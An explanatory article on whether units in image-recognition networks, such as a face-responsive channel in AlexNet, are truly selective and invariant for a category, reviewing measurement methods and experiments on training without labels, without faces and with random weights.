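# Whether units in image-recognition networks respond to a category regardless of size, pose, lighting and setting

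## The face unit in a network with no face class

An image classifier is a program that names what a photograph shows. Since 2012 most successful classifiers have been neural networks, which perform many steps of simple arithmetic using settings learned from labelled examples. Nobody specifies what the middle steps should compute, yet researchers often find single computing elements in trained networks, called units, that respond to one recognisable kind of thing, such as text, wheels or faces.

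In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) described a unit that responded to faces, although the network had no face class. They reported that it kept responding when the face's size, pose, lighting or surroundings changed. This would mean that a network trained only to name objects can also learn a general face detector. If the claim is wrong, or holds only for favourable pictures, naming a network's units explains less about the network than people who use this method think.

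### How an image classifier works

Yosinski and colleagues used a near copy of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes AlexNet's design. The input is an image of 227 by 227 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue, so the network starts from about 155,000 numbers. Every later unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation, or response.

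AlexNet is a convolutional network, so its early layers apply small filters across the image. CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, the notes to a Stanford course, gives the sizes. Each filter in the first layer covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which makes 363 weights plus one constant. The network places the filter over a corner of the image, computes one number, then moves the filter four pixels along and computes the next. The filter has 55 positions in each direction, and the resulting 55 by 55 grid of numbers is its activation map. The layer's 96 filters produce 96 maps. Using the same weights at every position cuts the layer from about 106 million parameters to 34,944. This assumes that a feature useful in one part of the image is also useful elsewhere in it.

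Each of these maps is a channel, produced by applying one filter at every position. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, uses "neuron" only for a single position in the map. In a convolutional layer, "unit" means the whole channel, and the face claim is about a unit in this sense.

Two further operations recur, the rectifier and pooling. The rectifier replaces every negative number with zero, so many different images can give an activation of exactly zero. Pooling shrinks a map by keeping one number per neighbourhood, usually the largest. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) gives a four-by-four example with the rows 1 1 2 4, 5 6 7 8, 3 2 1 0 and 1 2 3 4. Taking the maximum of each two-by-two block leaves 6 and 8 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. Swapping the 6 with the 5 beside it does not change the output, which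 is how pooling makes a response insensitive to very small shifts.

Each convolutional layer after the first takes the previous layer's maps as its input, up to the fifth layer, conv5. First-layer filters usually learn to detect edges and patches of colour, while deeper ones respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. Conv5 is followed by two layers of 4,096 units each, fc6 and fc7, in which every unit draws on the whole layer below. The last layer has 1,000 readout units, one for each class the network can assign. Their outputs are the class scores, which a final step, the softmax, converts into probabilities that sum to one. The units between the input and this last layer are called hidden units, and none of them has a label.

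One position in a deep map depends on a limited patch of the image, its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the width of that patch for a chain of *L* layers:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁s₂…sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer *l*, and the s terms are the step sizes of all the layers before it. With AlexNet's sizes, the layers up to conv5 contribute 10, 8, 32, 16, 32, 32 and 32 pixels, which gives a receptive field 163 pixels wide. The part that influences the response is smaller. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) covered images with a small patch at about 5,000 positions and recorded how much each unit's activation changed. In their ImageNet network, the region that mattered was about 60 pixels wide for conv4, against 131 in theory, and about 70 for the pooling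 layer just after conv5, against 195. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) gives a theoretical reason. Influence within the field approaches a bell curve, so the edges have little effect. A face that fills the frame is therefore much larger than the region that influences any one value in conv5, and the response to a close-up probably depends on part of the face.

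During training, the network receives a labelled image and produces its scores, and a loss function measures how far the scores are from the label. The training procedure then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this over the roughly 1.3 million training images of the ImageNet contest, which fall into 1,000 classes. The loss function compares only the last layer's scores with the label, so hidden units change in whatever way brings those scores closer to it.

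None of the 1,000 classes is "face", but many of the images contain faces. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) used a face detector and crowd workers to mark every human face in the dataset. Only three classes are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but 17% of the images contain at least one face, and in 106 classes more than half do. The share ranges from 97.5% for bridegroom to 0.1% for rock beauty, a saltwater fish. These figures exclude animal faces, such as those of cats, dogs and lions.

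Li and colleagues teach their students that convolutional networks dominated computer vision until about 2020 and that transformers have since taken over. In a vision transformer, a neuron usually means one hidden element of a small network that processes every patch of the image in the same way. The neuron can draw on the whole image even in the first layers, because a mechanism called attention passes information between patches.

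### What the webcam showed

At a machine-learning conference in 2014, Yosinski and Lipson's *Playing with Convnets* let visitors stand in front of a video camera and watch the activations they caused throughout a network. The 2015 paper turned this into a free tool. It draws each channel of a layer as a small greyscale picture and updates the pictures as the camera image changes. Next to the live view, it shows the nine training images that activate the selected channel most strongly, and images it synthesises by adjusting pixels to raise that channel's activation.

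This tool shows layer conv5 as 256 pictures, each 13 by 13 cells. Channel 151 (conv5-151) lit up where there was a face. The nine training images that activated it most all showed human faces, but in the live view and in photographs loaded from disk it also responded to a cat's face and to lions' faces. The paper describes the channel as "robust to changes in scale, pose, lighting, and context", which a user could see by changing the scene in front of the webcam. It also reports invariant detectors for shoulders and for text in the same layer.

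Yosinski and colleagues wrote that the network learns to identify faces and text because these are "useful partial information" for the classification it has to make later. This is plausible because AlexNet has a single path from input to output, so anything the last layer uses must first pass through conv5. They also pointed to the network of Zhou and colleagues, which was trained only to name scenes such as living rooms and playgrounds but contained detectors for chairs, books and sofas. Le and colleagues had earlier found a face neuron in a network trained without any labels. But Yosinski and colleagues did not test their explanation, for instance by switching the channel off and counting the resulting errors.

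When Yang and colleagues trained and tested networks on images with human faces blurred or covered in grey, accuracy fell by at most 1.0%. This suggests that human faces are not very useful to the classifier, but it is limited evidence against the explanation. A network trained without access to faces can learn to rely on other cues, and the experiment left animal faces unaltered. ImageNet has more than a hundred classes of dog, so a unit that detects both human and animal faces may be useful mainly for classifying animals.

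Interpreting single units was already an accepted practice. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) treated one unit at a time as an object detector, ran it over about 10 million image regions and displayed the regions with the highest activations. Some units responded most strongly to people or text, others to dot patterns or shiny reflections. Their method also included further training on a dataset with a "person" class, so it is a less clear example of a unit responding to a category the network had no label for. The webcam added movement, so a user could turn, step back or dim the lights while watching the same channel.

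The observation is weak evidence. The paper contains no response curve (a plot of the activation against the angle of the head or the brightness of the room). A person who turns in front of a webcam changes pose and lighting together, and nobody separated the two. The paper also has no count of false alarms, meaning strong responses to images without a face. The nine training images cannot replace that count, because channel 151 produces 169 numbers per image, or some 220 million over the training set, and the nine strongest examples reveal little about the rest. Nobody drew a sample of units either. The paper discusses three channels of conv5 by number and reports "many" detectors without giving the proportion, and it concedes that not all features correspond to natural parts. These gaps are not faults in a paper whose purpose was to present a tool, which anyone could download to repeat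 the exercise, but they do mean that "robust" records an impression.

In the same paper, the nine images that most strongly activated channel 2 of conv5 all showed dog faces, but in one webcam scene the channel also responded to flowers printed on a blanket. The paper notes that anyone who studied only the top nine images would have missed this. Later researchers call a unit that responds to several seemingly unrelated things polysemantic. Channel 151 had also looked like a detector of human faces until it responded to the cat, and the paper describes no systematic search for what else might activate it.

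When the camera showed a person and no object from the 1,000 classes, the network's output probabilities fluctuated sharply in response to tiny changes in the input, often just the webcam's electrical noise. The researchers had expected low but steady scores. The two layers before the output, fc6 and fc7, were similarly unstable, while conv5 was much steadier. A steady face response in one layer therefore does not guarantee steady behaviour by the network, at least for scenes outside its training classes.

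### Four claims in one

The sentence about channel 151 combines four claims, and a unit can satisfy some of them while failing others.

Calling the unit a face unit means that it is selective for faces, so it responds more to them than to everything else. The simplest measure of selectivity is the unit's average activation over images with faces minus its average over images without them. This difference depends heavily on what the images without faces show. A unit that easily separates faces from cars may do badly at separating them from clocks and footballs.

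The word "robust" adds a claim of invariance, the degree to which a unit's response stays the same when the image changes but its category does not. Properties that vary in this way, such as pose or lighting, are called nuisance variables. If *a(x)* is the activation for image *x*, and *T* is a change such as dimming the light, perfect invariance to *T* means *a(T(x)) = a(x)*. A unit that outputs zero for every image meets this condition, so invariance is meaningful only if the unit is also selective.

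The network's design largely accounts for how it handles changes in position, even before training. A response is equivariant when a change in the image produces a matching, predictable change in the activations. For convolution and shifts, Li and colleagues write this as Conv(Translate(X)) = Translate(Conv(X)). Neighbouring cells in conv5 correspond to points 16 pixels apart in the image, so if a face slides 32 pixels to the right, the bright spot in channel 151 should move two cells to the right. The map is equivariant because it shifts with the face, while its largest value is close to invariant because it stays roughly the same. Anyone reporting a channel's invariance has to say which of the two they measured. The design contains nothing comparable for size, pose or lighting, the changes that Yosinski and colleagues listed.

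The network had no face label, but it was trained with supervision on 1,000 other labels. Several of those labels nearly always accompany faces, so a face detector could develop from them. Measuring how much the labels contribute requires comparing networks trained with different labels, or with none.

The remaining claim is that the channel tracks the category itself, and not something that usually comes with it. Observers chose the word "face", but since the channel responds to people, cats and lions, the category would have to be at least as broad as mammal faces. The channel might instead respond to a simpler pattern, such as two dark spots side by side on a lighter oval. A unit like that would be selective for faces in ordinary photographs, would tolerate a fair range of sizes and lighting, and could arise without a face label, but it would also respond to other objects with the same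 pattern, such as an electrical socket.

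## How selectivity and invariance are measured in one unit

If an electrical socket activates channel 151, that is evidence against calling the channel a face unit, but one example can't show how selective the channel is. Measuring selectivity requires a large set of images, labels showing which ones contain the category, and a rule for turning the activations into a score. Researchers use several rules, and a unit can score high on one and low on another.

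### Selectivity

To compare average activations, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_A − μ_rest) / (μ_A + μ_rest)

The selectivity index is (μ_A − μ_rest) / (μ_A + μ_rest), where μ_A is the unit's mean activation over the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean over all other classes. For a convolutional channel, the activation map is first averaged over its positions, so that each image contributes one number. Because the rectifier has already removed negative values, the index runs from 0, when every class has the same mean, to 1, when only one class activates the unit. Dividing by the sum makes units with large and small activations comparable. An index of 0.5 means that the top class has three times the mean of the rest, and 0.9 means 19 times.

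Calculating the index from ImageNet's own classes would understate the selectivity of a face unit, because faces are spread over many classes. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for every image with a human face and 0 for every other image. By the counts of Yang and colleagues, its mean output would be 0.975 for the bridegroom class and about 0.17 for the other classes, which gives an index of only 0.70. Testing a unit for faces therefore requires sorting the images by whether they contain a face. The index is also low for a unit that carries a little information about every class, as Morcos and colleagues point out.

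Other measures set a threshold and treat the unit as a detector that fires when its activation is above it. Let *H* be the hit rate, the share of category images on which the unit fires (also called recall). Let *F* be the false-alarm rate, the share of other images on which it fires, and π the share of all test images that show the category. Then:

precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

accuracy = πH + (1 − π)(1 − F)

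informedness = H − F

Precision is the share of the images above the threshold that belong to the category. Zhou and colleagues measured a version of it by showing online workers the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly, with the active region marked. The workers named what the images had in common and then picked out the ones that did not fit. If 50 of the 60 fit the name "lamp", the unit's precision is 83%. Around 60% of the units in each layer passed the 75% cut-off. The workers chose the name after seeing the images, which makes a good fit more likely. The nine top images of channel 151 would give it a precision of 100% for "human face", although it also responds to cats and lions.

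Accuracy is the share of all images that the detector sorts correctly. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, used it to find the face neuron in their network trained without labels. Their test set held 37,000 images, 13,026 of them faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 equally spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and kept the best accuracy. The best neuron reached 81.7%. Always answering "no face" would score 64.8%, so the neuron made just over half as many errors. Because they picked the best of many neurons, a fairer baseline is the best of 100,000 simple linear filters sampled at random from the training set, which reached 74%.

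An invented example shows how widely these numbers can differ. A test set has 10,000 images, of which 100 show faces. At some threshold a unit fires on 80 of the faces and on 198 of the other images, so *H* is 80%, *F* is 2% and informedness is 0.78. Precision is only 29%, because there are so many non-faces that 2% of them outnumber the 80 hits. If the 60 strongest activations all come from faces, precision among the top 60 is 100%. Raising the threshold until only those 60 images pass gives an accuracy of 99.6%, only slightly above the 99.0% for a unit that never fires.

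In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found disagreements of this kind among real units. They also used a stricter measure, recall at perfect precision, which is the share of a category's images that activate the unit more than any image outside the category does. If the 61st image in the invented ranking is not a face, this share is 60%. Reporting *H* and *F* separately is usually most informative, because neither depends on how common faces are in the test set.

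A convolutional channel also has a location for each activation, which allows a test of whether it responds to the face or to something nearby. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared each channel's active region with regions that people had labelled pixel by pixel. They set the threshold so that only 0.5% of a channel's activations, over all positions and images, exceeded it. They then enlarged the activation map to the size of the image and kept the area above the threshold. With *M* for this area and *R* for the labelled region, the intersection over union is:

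IoU = Σ|M ∩ R| / Σ|M ∪ R|

The sums include only images with labels of the relevant kind, such as objects or textures. Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector if its IoU exceeded 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that this cut-off is surprisingly low and unexplained. The objection has some force, because two regions of equal size with an IoU of 0.04 share less than 8% of their area.

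These values are low partly because the method counts only about 0.5% of all pixels as active. If faces cover 5% of pixels, even a channel that is active only on faces cannot score much above 0.1. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a unit that locates airplanes has an IoU of 9.0%. IoU is therefore better for ranking units for the same concept than for establishing that any of them is a detector.

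### Invariance

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) says that an invariant unit's response has to stay the same only for a given value of what the unit represents. A face unit can therefore be invariant to lighting even if its response to a mug changes with the light.

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, turned this idea into a score. They choose a threshold for each unit so that it fires on a small share *G* of randomly drawn images, normally 1%. Then they collect the images that activate the unit almost as strongly as possible, transform each one by various amounts, and measure the share *L* of the transformed versions on which the unit still fires. The invariance score is:

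S = L / G

An invented example shows why they divide by *G*. Unit A fires on 1% of all images. Its preferred images are frontal faces, and it fires on 72 of 90 turned versions of them, so *L* is 0.8 and *S* is 80. Unit B fires on 50% of all images and on 81 of the 90 turned faces, so *L* is 0.9 and *S* is 1.8. B fires on more of the turned faces, but its score is much lower because it fires so often on images in general. A score of 1 means the unit fires no more often on transformed preferred images than on images drawn at random.

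Goodfellow and colleagues would normally raise B's threshold until B fired on 1% of images. They could not do this if B gave the same maximum value for half of all images, and in such cases they accept a *G* above 1%. When *G* is 1%, *S* is *L* expressed as a percentage, so its highest possible value is 100.

They applied the score to networks trained without labels on outdoor photographs. One test used synthetic stripes. Another used video, and treated the same image patch up to five frames earlier or later as a transformed version of it. Video captures changes that are hard to synthesise, such as an object turning in depth. In a two-layer convolutional network, the score for shifting the stripes rose from 68.7 in the first layer to 95.3 in the second, while the score for turning in depth rose from 10.7 to 19.3. Five frames at 60 per second last a twelfth of a second, so these turns were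 much smaller than the change from a frontal face to a profile.

The score also contains no category. A unit whose preferred images are edges can score 100, so a high *S* supports a claim about faces only together with evidence of selectivity for them. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, add that nothing justifies the choice of 1%, and that counting firings suits modern networks poorly. They avoid thresholds by making a table with one row per image and one column per transformation, and calculating:

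NV = (mean variance within rows) / (mean variance within columns)

The ratio's numerator measures how much the activation varies when one image changes, and its denominator measures how much it varies between images. A ratio of zero means perfect invariance. The researchers treat values below 1 as approximate invariance but concede that no proper theory exists for interpreting these values.

A third invented unit, C, gives 10 for a frontal face and 5 for a profile, but never more than 4 for anything without a face. It responds less to profiles but still ranks faces in both poses above everything else, so a threshold of 4.5 separates them. If a mug gives 2 in both views, a table with one face and this mug has a mean row variance of 6.25 and a mean column variance of 18.25, so NV is 0.34. The score of Goodfellow and colleagues depends on where the 1% threshold falls, because C fires on every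 profile at 4.5 but on none at 6.

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, measure constancy directly. They rescale activations to between 0 and 1, then average them for each viewpoint of the unit's preferred category. The score is 1 minus the difference between the highest and lowest averages. If the highest average is 1 (rescaled from 10) and the lowest is 0.5 (rescaled from 5), C scores 0.5.

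Whether C's drop matters depends on how the rest of the network uses its response. For a yes-or-no decision about faces, the ranking is enough. Li, Cox and colleagues (2009), in *What response properties do individual neurons need to underlie position and clutter*, argue that preserving the ranking of objects, rather than the response magnitude, better describes the goal of neurons late in the primate visual system. In an artificial network, however, the next layer adds up weighted activations, so C contributes half as much to that sum for a profile as for a frontal face.

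### How the measures can mislead

Each measure needs a safeguard against units whose response never changes. A unit that always fires has *L* and *G* both equal to 1, so *S* is 1. NV would be zero divided by zero for a unit with no variance, so Quiroga and colleagues set it to 1 by convention. Madan and colleagues take the square root of selectivity times invariance, so a unit with no selectivity scores zero however invariant it is.

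A unit's top images can leave out both misses and false alarms. In AlexNet's layer fc6, Gale and colleagues found a unit for which 59 of the top 60 images showed monarch butterflies. The other 1,182 monarchs in their set activated it less, and 72 of them did not activate it at all. Top images are also a poor guide to invariance, because ranking by activation favours the pose and lighting the unit responds to best. Goodfellow and colleagues also start from images that produce near-maximal activation, so *L* describes tolerance around the unit's strongest responses and may not hold for an ordinary face.

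For a convolutional channel, the result also depends on how the researcher reduces the map to one number. Taking the maximum or the mean removes the effect of a shift, as long as the whole pattern stays on the map. Quiroga and colleagues instead calculate the variance at each position before averaging, so a shift counts as a change. A change in size can affect the maximum and the mean differently. If a small face gives a value of 10 in four cells of a conv5 map and zero elsewhere, and a larger face gives 10 in 40 cells, the maximum is still 10 but the mean is ten times higher.

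### Choosing the changes or searching for them

All these invariance measures need a set of changes to test, which researchers usually choose in advance. *Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) applies the score of Goodfellow and colleagues to images at ten sizes, from 0.3 to 1.2 times the original. Le and colleagues enlarged, shrank and shifted ten face images, and used ten photographed sequences of turning heads to test rotation. They then plotted the neuron's average response against each change. These curves have a clear scale, in degrees or pixels, and can be compared between units. But an average over ten faces can look steady even when the response to one of them falls sharply, and the test covers only the changes that researchers thought to include.

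The alternative is to search for images that differ as much as possible while the unit's activation stays high. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) reports that repeatedly synthesising preferred images from random starting points misses much of the variation a unit tolerates, and that a search explicitly rewarding variety finds more. Some units in fairly early layers responded to a repeating texture wherever its stripes fell. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to differences measured inside the network as well as in pixels.

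A search can find tolerances that researchers would not have thought to list, but it produces examples rather than a rate. Those examples depend on how the researchers measure difference and which images the search can produce. An image may also stop showing a face while the unit's activation stays steady. Under the conditional definition, continued firing after the face is gone is a failure of selectivity, so researchers must check that the images still show faces before counting them as evidence of invariance.

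## Why units for a category appear without a label for it

A network with no face class could develop a face unit for several reasons. Yosinski and colleagues favoured the explanation that detecting faces helps the network with the task it is learning. Faces are also common in photographs, so a training procedure that picks up recurring patterns may pick up faces whether or not detecting them helps. The architecture, meaning the arrangement of filters, layers and pooling, may also favour faces before training has changed any weights.

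These explanations predict different results. If usefulness matters most, the units in a trained network should match what its task requires. If frequency matters most, taking faces out of the training images should remove the face unit. If the architecture is enough, a network with random weights should already have a face unit. More than one explanation can be true. For example, random weights may make a few units respond slightly more to faces, and training may then increase that difference.

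### Learning from unlabelled video

Le and colleagues did without labels altogether. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained an autoencoder, a network that has to reconstruct its input from the features it computes. It had 1 billion weights, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. The network has three stages, each of which filters its input, pools neighbouring filter responses and rescales the result relative to the activity around it. Training lowers a cost, which for one stage is:

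cost = Σᵢ [ ‖W₂W₁ᵀxᵢ − xᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀxᵢ)²) ]

Here xᵢ is the stage's input for image *i*. The weights W₁ turn this input into features and W₂ reconstruct the input from them, so the first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes activity in each pool *j*. Hⱼ holds the pool's fixed weights, ε is a small constant, and λ, set to 0.1, multiplies this penalty. Because of the square root, two features that each have an activation of 1 add about 1.4 to the penalty if they share a pool and 2 if they belong to separate pools (taking the pool weights as 1). Training therefore tends to put features that are active together into the same pool. The formula has no term for faces or any other category.

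This network's best neuron reached 81.7% accuracy on the face test, where always answering "no face" would give 64.8%. Two control experiments help to explain this result. In the same architecture with random weights, before any training, the best neuron reached only 67.0%. Le and colleagues also ran a face detector over the training images, removed every image in which it found a face, and trained the network again. The best neuron then reached 72.5%. Compared with the untrained network, training added 14.7 percentage points with the full set of images and 5.5 with the reduced set.

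In this network, then, the architecture contributed little and the faces in the training images contributed a lot. The faces did not have to be very common, since the face detector found one in fewer than 3% of 100,000 patches sampled at random from the frames. The network also had neurons for human bodies (76.7% accurate) and cat faces (74.8%), which are both common in YouTube videos. But the experiment can't separate the effects of frequency and usefulness, because an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its images, and a feature reduces the total error more if its pattern occurs more often.

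The test set may also overstate how well the neuron detects faces. All the faces came from one collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, and all the other images came from ImageNet. Faces in Labeled Faces in the Wild are usually near the centre of the picture, so a neuron could do fairly well by responding to the typical framing of a portrait. A single linear filter, which amounts to a fixed template, made about a quarter fewer errors than always answering "no face".

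Le and colleagues concluded that the neuron was robust to changes in size, to shifts and to turns of the head. The result for shifts means more than it would in AlexNet because this network doesn't use the same filters at every position, so its design doesn't guarantee that a response moves with the object. The tests show that a neuron can become tolerant of these changes without labels, but they used only ten faces, too few to establish how far that tolerance extends to faces in general.

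### Objects that help to name a scene

Separating an object's usefulness from its frequency requires a task in which some common objects help little. Naming scenes is such a task, because almost every room has walls, and walls do little to distinguish a bedroom from an office. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with AlexNet's design on 2.4 million images from 205 scene categories, without any object labels. Of the 256 channels in the pooling layer after conv5, 141 detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. Units for the same object often responded most strongly to different versions of it, such as one type of lamp, or people at one scale.

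Their ImageNet network had the same design but a different set of units. Fifteen of them detected dogs, and online workers gave others names such as "face", "human face" and "animal face". The detected categories tended to follow ImageNet's own classes. This fits the usefulness explanation, but the two networks learned from different images, so frequency could also explain the difference.

Zhou and colleagues compared the number of units for each object in the scene network with how common the object was and how useful it was for telling scenes apart. They counted how often each kind of object occurred in 8,220 images with every object labelled. To measure usefulness, they found the object that best distinguished each scene category from the others, then counted how many categories each object was best for. The number of units had a correlation of 0.54 with frequency and 0.84 with usefulness.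 Based on the squares of these correlations, frequency alone could account for about 29% of the variation in the number of units, and usefulness alone for about 71%. Walls were the most common object in the labelled images, but buildings, which came fourth, had the most units.

This is fairly good evidence that usefulness matters more than frequency in a supervised network. But it comes from a single network, and useful objects are often common too. The direct test would be to change how useful an object is while keeping its frequency constant, and nobody did this.

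Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the classifier needed the objects. They removed labelled objects from an image one at a time, each time choosing the object whose removal least reduced the score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedroom images and the wall in 28%. The bookcase remained in 96% of the simplified bookstore images.

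A larger scene classifier gave similar results. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* examined VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained on 365 scene categories. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched fewer kinds of object (28) but slightly more parts (25). These figures count distinct concepts, and several units can match the same one. The counts are somewhat generous, and some matches may be accidental, because the researchers compared each unit with 1,825 concepts, kept the best match and accepted an IoU of just 4%.

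The researchers tested one of these units, number 150, more stringently. None of the scene labels was "airplane", although five relate to aviation: airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. The researchers applied a single threshold to the unit's highest activation anywhere in an image to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes, airliner and warplane, from its other classes. The balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the share of other images correctly left below the threshold, was 85.6%. Guessing would give 50%. In the notation used earlier, balanced accuracy equals (1 + *H* − *F*)/2, so the unit's informedness is 0.71.

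This network was not trained on ImageNet, so the unit's selectivity held on a new collection of photographs. That is stronger evidence than a set of top images from the training data. Still, pictures of airplanes often include sky or a runway, and a unit can score better on an image-level test by responding to those too. The unit's active region overlapped with airplanes, but not closely enough to rule out a contribution from the surroundings.

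The labels might still have helped indirectly, since 365 scene categories encode many distinctions between objects. The same researchers therefore examined an image generator trained on 2.21 million unlabelled photographs. People had selected these as kitchens, but nobody had marked the objects in them. One of the generator's middle layers had 19 units that matched whole objects and 41 that matched parts, such as pieces of ovens and chairs. The activations of these units come before the picture and help to produce it, so they are not responses to it. A threshold on one unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the finished image would contain a large window.

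Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, provide a closer parallel to the face unit. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet's images without the labels. Their training method, Barlow Twins, makes altered versions of each image and adjusts the network until the versions produce nearly the same output. It also makes the numbers in that output as independent as possible, which stops the network from producing the same output for every image.

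They then looked for units that responded significantly more to faces, bodies, scenes or written words than to other images, and found some for each category. The units kept their preferences on a second set of 400 images, which were in colour and showed a wider range of objects. Labels are therefore unnecessary for such units to appear, even in the architecture where Yosinski and colleagues found their face unit. A network trained with the usual 1,000 labels had them too. The result is consistent with the units appearing because they are useful, since features that separate faces from other things also help to distinguish one photograph from another. But the training also rewards invariance directly, by requiring similar outputs for altered versions of an image, so tolerance of those alterations would not be surprising.

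The choice of training task can also affect whether faces and objects share units. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained networks to recognize both faces and objects. The networks came to process the two largely separately, although nothing in the design required it. Because the training included labels for faces, the result is better evidence of how a network divides its units when it is trained to recognize faces than of whether face units can appear without face labels. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) followed up by testing networks trained on different combinations of face and object tasks with objects that look like faces. How the networks represented these objects depended on whether their training had included sorting objects into categories.

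Usefulness alone may not be enough for a network to develop units for a category. In small artificial networks built for the study, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that modules specialised only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and were more likely to do so when the network had few resources. Faces are probably more separable than most categories, since they look alike and differ from nearly everything else. However, these networks were much simpler than AlexNet, and the study measured the specialisation of whole modules, each made up of many units.

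### Training without faces

The frequency explanation predicts that a network trained without faces will have no face unit. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this by training AlexNet on ImageNet after removing images with faces. A face-detection program screened the images, and two people then checked them independently. The researchers discarded every image in which either person found a human or primate face, including faces in cartoons and artwork. They also dropped classes with fewer than 640 images left. This reduced the training set from about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes to 662,619 in 736 classes.

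To find face channels, the researchers measured the average activation of each conv5 channel for 205 categories, one of which was faces. A channel qualified if faces activated it significantly more than the next-highest category did. The ordinary AlexNet had four such channels and the face-deprived network had two. On average, the channels' response to faces was 3.63 times their response to the next-highest category in the ordinary network and 1.29 times in the deprived one. Five more deprived networks, trained from different random starts, each had one or two face channels.

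The channels are much weaker in the deprived networks, but they do not vanish. One or two such channels probably need no special explanation. Conv5 has 256 channels, and if their strongest responses were spread evenly over the 205 test categories, each category would produce the strongest response in about 1.25 channels. Channels must also pass a significance test, which lowers the expected number, but the count for the deprived networks is close to what an ordinary unfamiliar category might get. The ratio of 3.63 in the normal network is harder to explain this way.

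The whole layer retained more information about faces than these channels suggest. Xu and colleagues trained new classifiers on the output of conv5. These recognised 86.5% of faces as faces with the deprived network, against 93.9% with the ordinary one. The deprived network did slightly better at telling 133 people apart, at 69.3% against 65.9%. The pattern was much the same in ResNet-18, a deeper network, where the deprived version scored 92.9% against 96.0% for recognising faces and 65.3% against 59.8% for telling people apart. Xu and colleagues suggest that features learned from other objects can be combined to describe faces, which seems the simplest explanation.

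The ordinary network's two most face-selective channels responded less to 20 faces when they were upside down, but the deprived network's two showed no significant difference. The deprived network's channels may therefore be detecting parts or textures that are present in either orientation, and may not depend at all on how a face's parts are arranged.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the screening removed human and primate faces but did not target those of dogs, cats and lions, which also have two eyes above a nose and mouth. Channel 151 responded to cats and lions, so a similar channel could have formed from the animals that remained, which makes the surviving selectivity less surprising. Second, the deprived network learned from about half as many images and from fewer classes, so some of its weaker selectivity may come from the smaller training set rather than the missing faces.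 A control network trained on a random half of ImageNet would have measured this.

Despite these problems, the results agree with those of Le and colleagues' autoencoder experiment. In both cases, training without human faces produced some preference for faces, and including human faces made that preference considerably stronger.

### Selectivity before any training

Neither experiment on removing faces rules out a contribution from the architecture. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) looked for face units in AlexNet before any training, with every weight drawn at random. They tested the units on 200 greyscale images in each of six categories: faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They counted a unit as face-selective if its mean response to faces was significantly higher than its mean response to every other category.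 On average across 100 random networks, about 250 units in conv5 met this condition.

"Unit" has a narrower meaning in this study. Baek and colleagues counted each position of each channel separately, which gives 43,264 units in conv5, so 250 is 0.58% of the total. They did this because selectivity differed between positions of the same channel, even though all positions use the same filter. One would expect a trained face channel to respond wherever the face is, so the untrained units are not direct counterparts of channel 151.

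Random weights can produce face-selective units even if the weights have no bias towards faces. Each unit in conv5 computes a complicated but fixed function of the image. Photographs of faces resemble one another, so a randomly chosen function will often give them similar values. Among tens of thousands of these functions, some will by chance give faces higher values than hands or chairs. With 200 images per category, a significance test can detect even a modest difference in the averages.

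The study's results support this account. Among the units for which the researchers reconstructed preferred images, 465 were selective for faces, 772 for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. They also found selective units for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Classes whose images formed tight, well-separated clusters in conv5's responses tended to have more selective units, with a correlation of 0.585. Baek and colleagues conclude that faces may have no special status and that categories with a simple, distinctive layout are generally favoured.

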